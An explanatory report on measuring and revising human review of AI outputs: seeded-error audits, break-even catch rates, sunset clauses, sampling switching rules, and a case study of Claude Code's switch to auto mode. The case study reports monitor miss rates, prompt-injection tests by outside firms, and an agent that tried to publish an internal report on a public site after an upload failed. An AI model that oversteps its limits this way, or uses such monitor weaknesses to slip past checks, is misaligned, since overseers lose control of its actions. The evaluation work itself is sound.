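Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images with projected threats from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat didn't fit the image or because no attacker would have put it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of projected threats, but the researchers conclude that this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch.

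They still consider TIP useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who do well on it also do better on a certification test. The insurer's seeds could likewise show a decline even if the 60% figure is too high. Its own past errors are also more realistic than a pasted image. But the insurer only knows about errors that someone eventually found, so its seeds may leave out the ones that are hardest to notice.

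Seeds also make errors more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Adding 50 seeds raises the error rate in the insurer's queue from 13% to 15%, which probably has little effect on the catch rate. At an error rate of 1%, the same 50 seeds would raise it to 3.4%, and the measured catch rate might not hold once the seeding stopped.

Another reason to keep seeding known errors is that it may help reviewers catch real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments in which students searched for rare letters on a screen. Adding extra screens with known targets helped them find the real ones, raising their catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment. But when the extra screens showed only one of two possible targets, the students got no better at finding the other. Clerks who see seeded errors only in amounts might therefore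 check amounts more closely but get no better at checking policy numbers. The mix of seeded errors should match the mix of real errors and be updated when the real mix changes.

The third objection is that secret tests damage trust. Mitchell and colleagues call such monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. If bonuses depended on catching seeds, clerks would have a reason to learn what seeds look like and tell each other. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed seeds with a break, a change of task or retraining.

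There is little evidence on morale, and it comes from airports. Screeners reported that TIP made their work more engaging, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. But GAO reports that the TSA changed its annual certification test after screeners said parts of it caused unnecessary anxiety that affected their performance. Screeners can lose their jobs for failing that test, while a missed TIP image leads to training at worst.

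### Blind second review

In a *blind second review*, a second person redoes a sample of reviewed items from the source material, without seeing the model's values or the first reviewer's decision. A third person settles any differences. This measures the share of real errors that the first reviewer catches, so it avoids relying on seeded errors that may be unrealistic.

Rereading a random sample of reviewed letters takes many readings to find a few errors. A sample of 200 would contain about 26 errors, of which the clerks would have caught about 16. At $8 for each careful reading, the insurer would pay $1,600 to estimate the share of errors caught, with an interval of 43% to 78%. The 50 seeds cost $200 in clerks' time, plus the work of preparing them, and give a narrower interval.

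The insurer can do better by sampling only the approvals, since it already has a record of every correction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements to detect rubber-stamping. Clerks approve 1,844 letters a month and correct 156. If a second reading of 200 approvals finds 11 errors, the estimated number of missed errors is 11/200 × 1,844, or about 101. The catch rate is then

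156 / (156 + 101) ≈ 61%

with an interval of roughly 47% to 73%, close to that of the seeds. This assumes that all 156 corrections were right, so someone should check those too, which also shows how often clerks spoil correct letters.

Second reviewers also miss errors. *FAST²* (2017), a paper on software that helps researchers find relevant studies, cites an estimate that a person screening documents finds about 70% of the relevant ones. If the insurer's second reader also missed 30% of the errors in the approved letters, the estimated share of errors caught in review would be 156/(156 + 71), or about 69%. A second reader who types the fields from the page should miss fewer errors than one who checks the model's values, but an ambiguous date can still mislead both reviewers.

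Seeding errors takes little enough work to do every month, and a second review once or twice a year shows whether the seeded errors are realistic. If clerks catch 80% of the seeded errors but only 50% of the real ones, the seeded errors are too easy. The second review is much less useful when errors are very rare. At an error rate of 1%, 200 letters contain about two errors, so seeding is the only practical test.

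### Repairs and the evidence for them

When the catch rate is low, the obvious fix is to give reviewers fewer cases. The ICO asks for manageable caseloads, but the sources here include no experiment on how much extra time improves the catch rate. The insurer can calculate how much improvement it would need. If it lowered the threshold to 0.93, clerks would review 1,100 letters containing 210 errors, and the same staff could spend almost 11 minutes on each letter instead of six. They would have to catch 74% of those errors to match the 156 they catch now.

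Reviewers also need the source evidence beside the output. The case for this is mostly logical, but *Counting the Bandages* gives some indirect support. It tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that could look up figures in company accounts. In one test, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the misses came from not looking. People may look at the evidence and still misread it. The insurer can check for this by recording whether a clerk who missed a seeded error had opened the relevant page. The insurer should show the whole page, because if the image were cropped to the deposit, the deposit would look like the right amount.

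Rejecting an output should be as easy as approving it. At the insurer, a clerk should be able to hold a payment with one click and fill in the form later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding must not harm the career of a reviewer who has speed targets, and that reviewers should give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only rejections need a reason, approving is less work. But at 15 seconds each, reasons for all 1,844 approvals would take nearly eight hours a month, and clerks might soon paste the same sentence every time. Asking for a reason on a random tenth of approvals would take less time. These recommendations are sensible but still need testing.

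A stated reason for escalation, such as "the amount could be $1,200 or $7,200", shows the clerk where to start. But the clerk might then check only that field, much as the students in the search experiments improved only on the targets they had been shown. The insurer can test for this by putting some seeds in other fields.

An EU rule says airport screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on aviation security research. The rule is not evidence that 20 minutes is the right limit, and reading letters is different work. The insurer could rotate clerks from reviewing to typing fields for the audit sample. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular unaided practice to keep reviewers competent, and typing the fields would give clerks that practice while producing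 labels the insurer needs anyway.

Feedback has the most direct experimental support, though that support is modest. In the last search experiment, students who learned the result of each seeded trial found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for those who didn't. The difference between the groups was not significantly larger in blocks with seeds than in blocks without them, so feedback may not explain all of it. The same paper cites research in which airports that adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that hadn't, but the two sets of airports may have differed in other ways. Giving feedback on seeds takes little effort, and it also lets clerks know not to contact the claimant about a planted error.

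Because the evidence is so limited, the insurer should test a repair before relying on it. For a new screen layout, it can randomly assign each letter to the old or new layout and compare the catch rates on seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, it needs about 150 seeds for each layout, which takes six months at 50 seeds a month or three months at 100.

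## Deciding whether to keep, change or retire a review rule

With seeded errors and second readings, the insurer can estimate how many errors a rule's queue contains and what share of them its clerks catch. Deciding whether to continue the rule is then much easier if the insurer wrote down the rule's purpose when adopting it.

### The record each rule needs

A record for the insurer's uncertainty rule could look like this:

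| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure it guards against | The model misreads a field that affects a payment |
| Evidence at adoption | 260 errors in the 2,000 lowest-scoring letters, a catch rate of 60%, $4 a review, $200 an error |
| Owner | The head of claims |
| Review date | 12 months after adoption, or as soon as the insurer changes the model |
| Result that would end it | A blind reading of 400 letters from the queue finds no more than 3 errors |

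The last entry follows from the costs. If fewer than 2% of the letters in the queue are wrong, a $4 review loses money even if the reviewer catches every error. Three errors in 400 letters give a 95% upper bound of about 1.9%, just under that limit. The entry uses all errors in the queue, not just those caught, because otherwise reviewers could cause the rule to be retired by carelessly missing errors.

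The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, gives governments similar advice in *Reviewing the Stock of Regulation*. It recommends that, when making a regulation, they also decide when to review it and what data the review will need. An insurer that starts collecting data two years after making a rule can't find out how many errors the letters used to contain. Writing the end condition in advance also makes it harder for people to defend a rule later by finding a new purpose for it.

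The OECD also advises that the bodies that enforce a regulation shouldn't normally review it themselves, although they should provide information. At the insurer, the manager of the review team knows the most about the rule but may lose staff if it ends. That manager should supply the figures and let someone else decide.

Rules written in a hurry need an earlier review date. In Slovenia, any rule adopted under emergency procedures must be reviewed after two years, according to the OECD's *Keeping rules fit for purpose through evaluation and review* (2025). If the insurer adds a rule in the week after an embarrassing payment error, a review within three months might be reasonable.

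### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews in government

Governments use two main methods to stop old rules from staying in force unexamined. A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless someone decides to continue it. A *retrospective review* examines how a rule has worked, usually by a deadline, but the rule stays in force if nobody does the review.

Deadlines alone don't ensure that reviews happen. UK departments generally have to review regulations with significant effects within five years. In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that scrutinises evidence on regulation, counted 85 overdue reviews. RPC (2025) also reported that departments were completing only 40% of reviews on time in 2021. Publishing the backlog by department and writing to the heads of the worst ones seems to have helped, because the number fell to 47 by December. It was still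 47 the following May, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), partly because more reviews had become overdue. The energy department had missed two of its own deadlines.

A completed review may not lead to any change. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which nobody acted on a review's well-supported recommendation to amend a regulation. RPC wants every such recommendation to come with an owner, an action plan, a timetable, a named team or official, and a way to track progress.

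The OECD's *Ex post evaluation* reports that only 7 of 38 member countries require periodic evaluation of all their primary laws, and 14 have no such requirement. It also finds that in 21 of the 38, evaluations don't assess whether regulations achieve their objectives.

Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses unless someone justifies keeping it. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Sunsetting lists* explains that many Australian regulations lapse automatically after ten years, and that the government gives parliament a list of those due to lapse up to 18 months in advance. The responsible agency reviews whether each one is still fit for purpose. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 11*, the regulation can lapse, the government can remake it with or without changes, or parliament can roll it over.

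Exemptions can weaken this system. Stephen Argument, a former legal adviser to the Australian Senate committee that scrutinised regulations, believes exempting the country's migration regulations seriously undermined the system and arguably encouraged other agencies to ask for exemptions.

Most evidence on the results of expiry dates comes from US states, which began to adopt sunset laws in the 1970s. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by an economist who co-wrote the underlying study, associates these laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that expiry dates caused a rise this large. The average effect shrank considerably when the researchers left out states without a good comparison, and the estimates for some groups of states were negative. The more useful finding is that gains tended to taper off after about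 five years. The proposed explanation is that early reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and the remaining agencies then learned how to survive them. By the 1990s, several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with performance audits.

Another difficulty is that adding expiry dates to existing rules can itself draw objections, as happened recently in the US. An executive order of April 2025 told several federal agencies to add expiry dates to their energy regulations. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued a rule that put one-year expiry dates on 53 regulations, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). The Department of Energy issued a similar rule in May 2026 but withdrew it in July after objections. Commenters said the process bypassed meaningful public input and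 didn't properly assess whether letting the regulations expire would serve the public interest, according to National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The department may still adopt the same provisions through a slower procedure.

If nobody acts, a scheduled review leaves a useless rule in place, while a sunset clause can remove one that prevents serious harm. The insurer could avoid both outcomes by replacing its uncertainty rule with sampling if the review date passes without a decision. The letters would then pass without routine review, but auditors would read some of them every week. Rules that guard against very large losses or meet a legal duty shouldn't lapse. If their review date is missed, the decision should go to the owner's superior, and the exemption from lapsing should have its own review date.

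Under the withdrawn US rule, amending a regulation would not have extended its expiry date. That detail is worth copying for review rules, because a team could otherwise keep a rule going indefinitely by adjusting its threshold every few months.

### Why a rule catches nothing

On the review date, the record may show that clerks have caught few errors or none. There are at least five possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

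| Reason | Test | Response if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The errors have gone | Do a blind second review of a sample of the queue | Withdraw the rule in stages |
| Reviewers miss the errors | Seed known errors in the queue | Repair the reviewing |
| Another check stops the errors first | Run both checks on the same saved letters and count the errors that only one of them catches | Keep the cheaper check and note the dependence in its record |
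| The rule deters the errors | Announce lighter checking to a random group and audit everyone | Keep enough checking to deter |
| The harm is rare | Estimate its frequency and cost from evidence outside the queue | Compare the expected loss with the cost of review |

The second reading and the seeds are a sensible place to start, since the insurer may already be running both. If the second reading finds many errors in letters that clerks approved, the model is still making errors and clerks are missing them. If it finds almost none and clerks catch most of the seeds, the review works but there are few errors to find. More than one reason can apply, so even if the catch rate is low, the model may also have improved.

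A check's value is easy to misjudge when another check catches many of the same errors. Suppose software compares every policy number with the insurer's records before a letter reaches a clerk. Out of 50 wrong numbers, the software stops 48 and clerks catch one of the other two. Without the software, the clerks would have caught about 30, so their check would look useful if judged on records from before the software arrived, but useless on current ones. The decision depends on the one error that only the clerks catch, and catching it is worth $200. The insurer can stop having clerks check policy numbers, but only while the software check runs. If two managers each retire their own check because the other one exists, all 50 wrong numbers get through.

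A later check reduces what each error clerks catch is worth, but not the number they catch. If most underpaid claimants complain and the insurer corrects the payment, the $200 should cover only the complaint, the correction and the losses that remain.

Review can deter only people who know about it. Garages that know clerks read their invoices may be less inclined to inflate them, though the prospect of review doesn't make the insurer's model read more carefully. Secretly exempting some invoices from review wouldn't measure this deterrence, because the garages would behave as before. The insurer would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the garages that it now checks one invoice in ten, and then audit both halves equally. If inflated amounts became more common in the half that was told, full checking had been deterring them. The test would lead to some fraud, so the insurer should leave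 out very large invoices. It would also underestimate the effect if garages told each other about the change.

For rare harm, the rule's own records are almost useless, as one of the following examples shows.

### Three rules that catch little

A short calculation shows how good the reviewing would have to be. If a share e of the outputs in a queue is wrong, a review costs c and an error costs L, the rule breaks even at a catch rate of

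c / (e × L)

At the insurer's normal error rate of 13%, this is 4/(0.13 × 200), or about 15%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting a similar figure for AI agents, which is the lowest reviewer success rate at which an agent would still meet its reliability target. The numbers in these three cases are invented, like the rest of the insurer's figures.

Suppose a model upgrade leaves only 12 errors among the 2,000 letters that the rule sends to review each month. The reviews cost $8,000. They save $1,440 if reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and would save only $2,400 if reviewers caught them all. The break-even catch rate is 333%, so no training or better screen could make the reviews worth their cost, and the insurer should retire the rule.

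A much narrower rule might still be worth having. If 8 of the 12 errors were among the 100 lowest-scoring letters, reviewing only those letters would cost $400 and save $960. With so few errors, that pattern could easily be due to chance, so the insurer should check it on another month's letters before adopting the rule.

Suppose instead that there was no upgrade and the queue still holds 260 errors, but clerks catch only 10% of them. The reviews save $5,200 and cost $8,000, so this rule loses money too. Retiring it would save the insurer $2,800 a month. Raising the catch rate to 60% would be worth far more, because the same reviews would then save $31,200, a net gain of $23,200. Even a smaller improvement would help, since the rule breaks even at a catch rate of about 15%.

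These two cases look similar in the clerks' records. Clerks correct about 7 letters a month after the upgrade and 26 when they review badly, both less than 1.5% of the letters they read. A manager who saw only these figures might retire both rules. Rereading 200 approved letters would clearly distinguish the cases, because it would turn up about 24 errors in the badly reviewed queue and probably no more than one or two after the upgrade.

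A repair also needs a deadline. If the catch rate is still below 15% after six months, the insurer should stop paying for the reviews and deal with the errors another way, such as by asking claimants to confirm the amount before it pays.

The third rule covers legal notices sent to the insurer. The model extracts the date by which the insurer must respond. In one notice in 100,000, a wrong date leads to a missed deadline and a loss of $5 million. The average loss is therefore $50 a notice, and a $4 review that catches 60% of the wrong dates prevents $30 of it.

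Clerks have reviewed 2,000 notices under this rule without catching such an error. If the estimates are right, there was a 98.8% chance that they would catch none, so this is hardly evidence against the rule. The rule would stop being worthwhile only if the error occurred in fewer than one notice in 750,000. Clerks would have to review about 3.7 million notices without finding an error to establish this with 95% confidence from review results alone, which would take more than 150 years at 2,000 notices a month.

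The insurer therefore has to estimate the frequency from other evidence, such as losses at other insurers, near misses, and how many separate things must go wrong before it misses a deadline. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true frequency were one in a million, a review would prevent only $3 of loss on average and would no longer be worth $4. The insurer might still pay the extra dollar to reduce its chance of a $5 million loss.

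The catch rate is also uncertain, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. But this rule breaks even if clerks catch just 8% of errors, and planting known errors in some notices would show whether they do.

| Per month | After the upgrade | Poor reviewing | Rare large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in the 2,000 items | $2,400 | $52,000 | $100,000 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% | 60% |
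| Expected number of costly errors caught | 7 | 26 | 0.012 |
| Loss prevented | $1,440 | $5,200 | $60,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Break-even catch rate | 333% | 15% | 8% |
| Decision | Retire | Repair | Keep |

The rule with the fewest catches prevents the most loss, but review may not be the best protection against missed deadlines. Software could calculate the earliest possible deadline from the date the notice arrived and hold every notice for which the model gives a later one. If this check prevented nine-tenths of the losses, the expected loss would fall to $5 a notice. Review would then prevent only $3 of that, and the insurer could consider retiring this rule as well.

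### Withdrawing review in stages

The case for retiring a rule depends on estimates, so the insurer should withdraw the reviews in a way that limits the damage if those estimates are wrong. For the rule that the model upgrade made unnecessary, it could do this in three stages.

The first is a silent run, in which clerks keep reviewing while software records what would have happened without them. Auditors type the fields for a sample of the letters, and the insurer compares their entries with the model's original values. The comparison shows how many errors would have taken effect without review, at no risk to claimants.

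A silent run works here because clerks see each output only after the model has finished it. Chatrath and colleagues point out that records of finished work can be replayed under any number of review rules. Replay isn't possible when a person approves or corrects an agent's steps during the work, because removing a correction changes what the agent does next. The organisation then has to run the agent under the new rule or simulate that run.

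In the second stage, the insurer exempts a random tenth of the letters, or 200 a month. Software picks them so that clerks can't choose the ones that look easy. Letters that need a person's approval for another reason still get it. Auditors read all 200 afterwards. At the new error rate of 0.6%, they should find about one error. If the rate is still 13%, they would find about 26, and reviewers would still have checked the other 1,800 letters.

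The random draw also provides a fair comparison between letters with and without review. The OECD recommends comparing a regulation's observed effects with what would have happened otherwise. Governments usually have to estimate the latter, but an insurer can observe it directly. The insurer may also discover effects that the silent run couldn't show, for example that the payments team relied on clerks to spot duplicate claims, although no rule required this.

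In the third stage, all the letters pass and auditors read 50 of them a week. The trigger keeps running in the background and marks the letters that the old rule would have escalated, and the auditors draw their sample from those. Without the marks, a random sample of 300 from all 10,000 letters would include only about 60 such letters.

Before it exempts any letters, the insurer should write down what would make it restore the reviews. The ICO suggests that organisations prepare a fallback for when reviewers find a serious fault, agree how long to use it while developers fix the system, and return to manual review if automated decisions no longer meet the accepted tolerances. At six minutes a letter, restoring 2,000 reviews a month would take 200 hours of work, so the insurer needs to know which trained clerks it could call back and how soon.

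### Switching rules from acceptance sampling

In *acceptance sampling*, a method long used in manufacturing, a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of goods and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many defects. *Switching rules* make inspection stricter or lighter depending on the results from recent batches.

The best-known version began as a US military standard. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the government issued one edition in 1963, and the American National Standards Institute adopted it in 1971 as Z1.4. The 2003 edition of Z1.4, the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, keeps the procedures of the last military edition except for a changed rule on when to stop. Its listed uses include inspecting data, records and administrative procedures, so people can also apply it outside factories.

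The switching rules in the table come from that last military edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The right-hand column adapts them to the letters that the insurer's old rule would have escalated. Each week's batch contains about 460 of these letters, and it fails if the auditors' sample includes two or more that the model misread.

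| Switch | Condition in the 1989 standard | What the insurer does after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | 10 batches in a row pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable | Auditors read 25 letters a week instead of 50 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails or is borderline, production becomes irregular, or other conditions justify it | Auditors read 50 letters a week again |
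| Normal to tightened | 2 batches out of 5 or fewer in a row fail | Clerks review every letter, and auditors still sample 50 |
| Tightened to normal | 5 batches in a row pass | Letters pass without review again |
| Tightened to stopped | 5 batches fail in total during tightened inspection | Clerks type the fields themselves until someone has fixed the cause |

Stopping means the buyer no longer accepts goods under the standard, not that inspection is no longer needed. For the insurer, it means the model's output no longer goes to the payment system.

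With samples of 50, a batch with a 13% error rate almost always fails, so if errors returned to that rate, clerks would be reviewing every letter again after about two weeks. At 3.3%, the rate at which review breaks even if it catches 60% of errors, a batch fails half the time, and there is an 81% chance that at least two of the next five fail. At 0.6%, a batch fails about 4% of the time, and a false alarm brings back full review only about once every four years.

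The insurer could set the limit on total defects at 6 errors in the 500 letters that auditors read over ten weeks. A count within that limit would support an error rate below about 2.4%, under the 3.3% break-even point.

Checks become lighter only after ten good batches but can become stricter again after one bad batch, because a delay in tightening them can cost far more than a delay in relaxing them. Waiting another week to go from reading 50 letters to reading 25 costs the insurer $200, while waiting another week to restore full review would cost about $5,400 if the error rate had gone back to 13%.

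The audit costs about $1,700 a month at the normal level. After subtracting that and the cost of the errors that clerks would have caught, the insurer saves about $4,800 a month by withdrawing the reviews. With the audit at the reduced level, it saves about $5,700 a month.

The American Society for Quality treats switching as essential. Its standard is built around a quality limit, the worst average error rate a buyer will tolerate over a continuing series of batches. The society says this limit applies only when inspectors also use the switching rules, so someone who takes one sample size from the tables and never changes it doesn't get the intended protection.

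These rules are a good model because they have been used for decades, but mainly on goods made by fairly steady processes. A new version of an AI model can change the error rate suddenly. After any change that requires retesting the threshold, the insurer should restore full review until the system passes, without waiting for a batch to fail. The insurer's auditors also need to read the samples within days, because a buyer can return a rejected batch of goods, but the insurer will already have paid many of the claims in a rejected batch.

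The method doesn't work for very rare errors. The Department of Defense says its plans suit quality limits of 0.01% or higher, not defect rates measured in parts per million. The missed deadlines occur in 10 notices per million, so the insurer could pass every batch for years without learning anything about that risk.

### Reasons to keep a rule that costs more than it saves

After the upgrade, the uncertainty rule costs the insurer $6,560 a month more than it saves. Some people will still want to keep it, partly because whoever retires a rule may be blamed for the next error. They could also reasonably point to a legal duty, accountability, staff training or public trust. For each of these purposes, the insurer should ask whether the rule serves it and whether something cheaper would serve it just as well.

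If a legal duty requires the review, the insurer has to keep the rule, whatever the result of the calculation. But a duty to have a person consider refused claims doesn't require a person to check every doubtful policy number. If a duty does cover the rule and reviewers catch very little, the insurer has to improve how they review.

Accountability seems a weak reason to keep the reviews, because a clerk who approves 500 letters a month probably can't answer for each payment in any useful sense. The clerk didn't choose the model or set the threshold, but may be blamed for both. It would be better to make the head of claims answerable for the model's error rate, log the values, scores and rules behind each payment, and give a claims handler the authority to correct mistakes. The log and the audit cost much less than 2,000 reviews.

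This doesn't fully answer someone who thinks a person should have considered their case. That objection is strong when the insurer refuses a claim, but a claims handler already decides those cases. It is much weaker when the question is whether software copied a number correctly.

Training is a better reason in principle, because clerks who never read letters won't be able to take over when the model fails. But clerks would learn little from the upgraded queue, since one who reads 500 of its letters a month would see about three errors and might miss one. Typing letters for the audit sample is better practice, and the insurer could also give each clerk 50 difficult past letters a month, then show them the answers. These monthly sets would cost $1,600 for four clerks, at $8 a letter. If the insurer still kept the rule for training, it should judge the rule by whether clerks get better at reading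 letters, not by how many errors they catch.

Public trust is the hardest benefit to measure. Claimants may be more comfortable with automatic payments if they know that a person checks the doubtful letters, which could be worth money to the insurer if it affects renewals. But the reassurance would be misleading if the reviewers caught only 10% of the errors. Publishing the audited error rate and giving claimants a quick way to reach someone who can correct a payment would be cheaper and easier to defend. Claimants might not find this as reassuring. To find out, the insurer could describe one arrangement to half of a random sample of claimants and the other to the rest, and ask how far they trust it to pay the right amount.

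If a reason still holds after these questions, the insurer should add it to the rule's record with the monthly cost and a new review date. The insurer must also update the entry for the result that would end the rule. For example, a rule kept for public trust could end once claimants trust the cheaper arrangement just as much.

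## Two review rules that were re-examined

The insurer's numbers are invented, but two organisations have published real figures on rules that people mostly clicked through. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to have its coding agent ask users to approve almost every action. In August 2026 it began to hand most of that checking to software. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a hospital in Nashville, reviewed 84 of the alerts that its records system shows to clinicians and changed or turned off 52.

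### From approving every command to automated checks

Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Under the original rule, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing anything or running a command, except for a few harmless commands. The type of action triggered the review, regardless of how likely the action was to be wrong. Anthropic was already warning that users might stop paying attention to what they approved.

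Anthropic first reduced approval prompts by adding a sandbox that limits the files and websites Claude Code can reach. Commands inside those limits need no approval. This cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to company figures in InfoQ (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Auto mode began as an optional preview, announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

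At that time users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August they approved 97%. Neither rate measures how many dangerous commands users missed, and rejections could have fallen because the agent had improved.

Users' settings are more informative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. If the users in those sessions agreed to switch to auto mode, it would add a check rather than replace one.

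Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

### One planted command per tester

To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic ran a test with seeded errors. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

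The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had rejected. The other two figures in this table follow from those totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table also shows that keeping both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. People who pay as little attention as these testers add almost nothing to the automated check.

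Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger doubt is whether the testers behaved like ordinary users. They had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

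The planted commands may also have been easier for the software to catch than real ones, because commands unrelated to the task stand out. Anthropic's more realistic test in March used 52 actions in which its agent had really gone too far. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The test included only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

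Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected or auto mode blocked in the August study. In March, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, so over-blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

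This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode and it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. But the figures may instead understate auto mode's advantage per hour of work, since its sessions probably run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

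Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped Anthropic find weaknesses, and the share of its simulated attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when the models ran with no permission checks, so the test could show almost no benefit from auto mode.

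Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. The published results from Apollo and Trajectory Labs don't compare auto mode with human reviewers. That comparison comes from the study of the 1,053 testers and the analysis of the flagged sessions, both of which Anthropic carried out or commissioned.

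Anthropic also stood to gain from the result. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users submitted about 25% more code changes. An agent that can work for hours without stopping to ask is more useful, so people will probably use it more. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17% miss rate. But a company in this position could choose which tests to run and which to publish.

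In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". The August figures are consistent with this, because an average catch rate of 13.6% could include a few people who catch nearly everything. A company whose engineers catch 95% of planted commands would have no reason to change its default as Anthropic did.

Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if they check better than Anthropic's testers did. A second engineer who reads the command alongside a list of the systems it would affect might do so, but someone answering another prompt in a long session probably wouldn't.

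At first, auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. Anthropic said this was to give administrators time to review the change. It may also have been less willing to rely on its evidence for the customers with the most to lose. But according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode has been the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283, and this default is no longer limited to certain plans. Administrators can still set a different one.

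### Plans and interruptions

Users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that people take plans more seriously. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms the user cares about, while a single command may mean little without the 20 before it.

However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because they may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as preferring another approach or changing their minds. Planting a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands, would show whether people notice it.

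Reviewing plans also can't replace checking actions, because agents sometimes try dangerous actions that weren't in the plan. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it.

Experienced users seem to have moved away from approving each step before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

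Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though users who no longer see prompts can object only by interrupting, so part of the increase may be objections they would otherwise have made at a prompt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The figures on automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day. Occasional users may behave differently after the same number of sessions.

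The most common reason people interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons on Anthropic's list, although some of the corrections may have done that. Interrupting is also too late if the agent has already done the damage, such as deleting a file.

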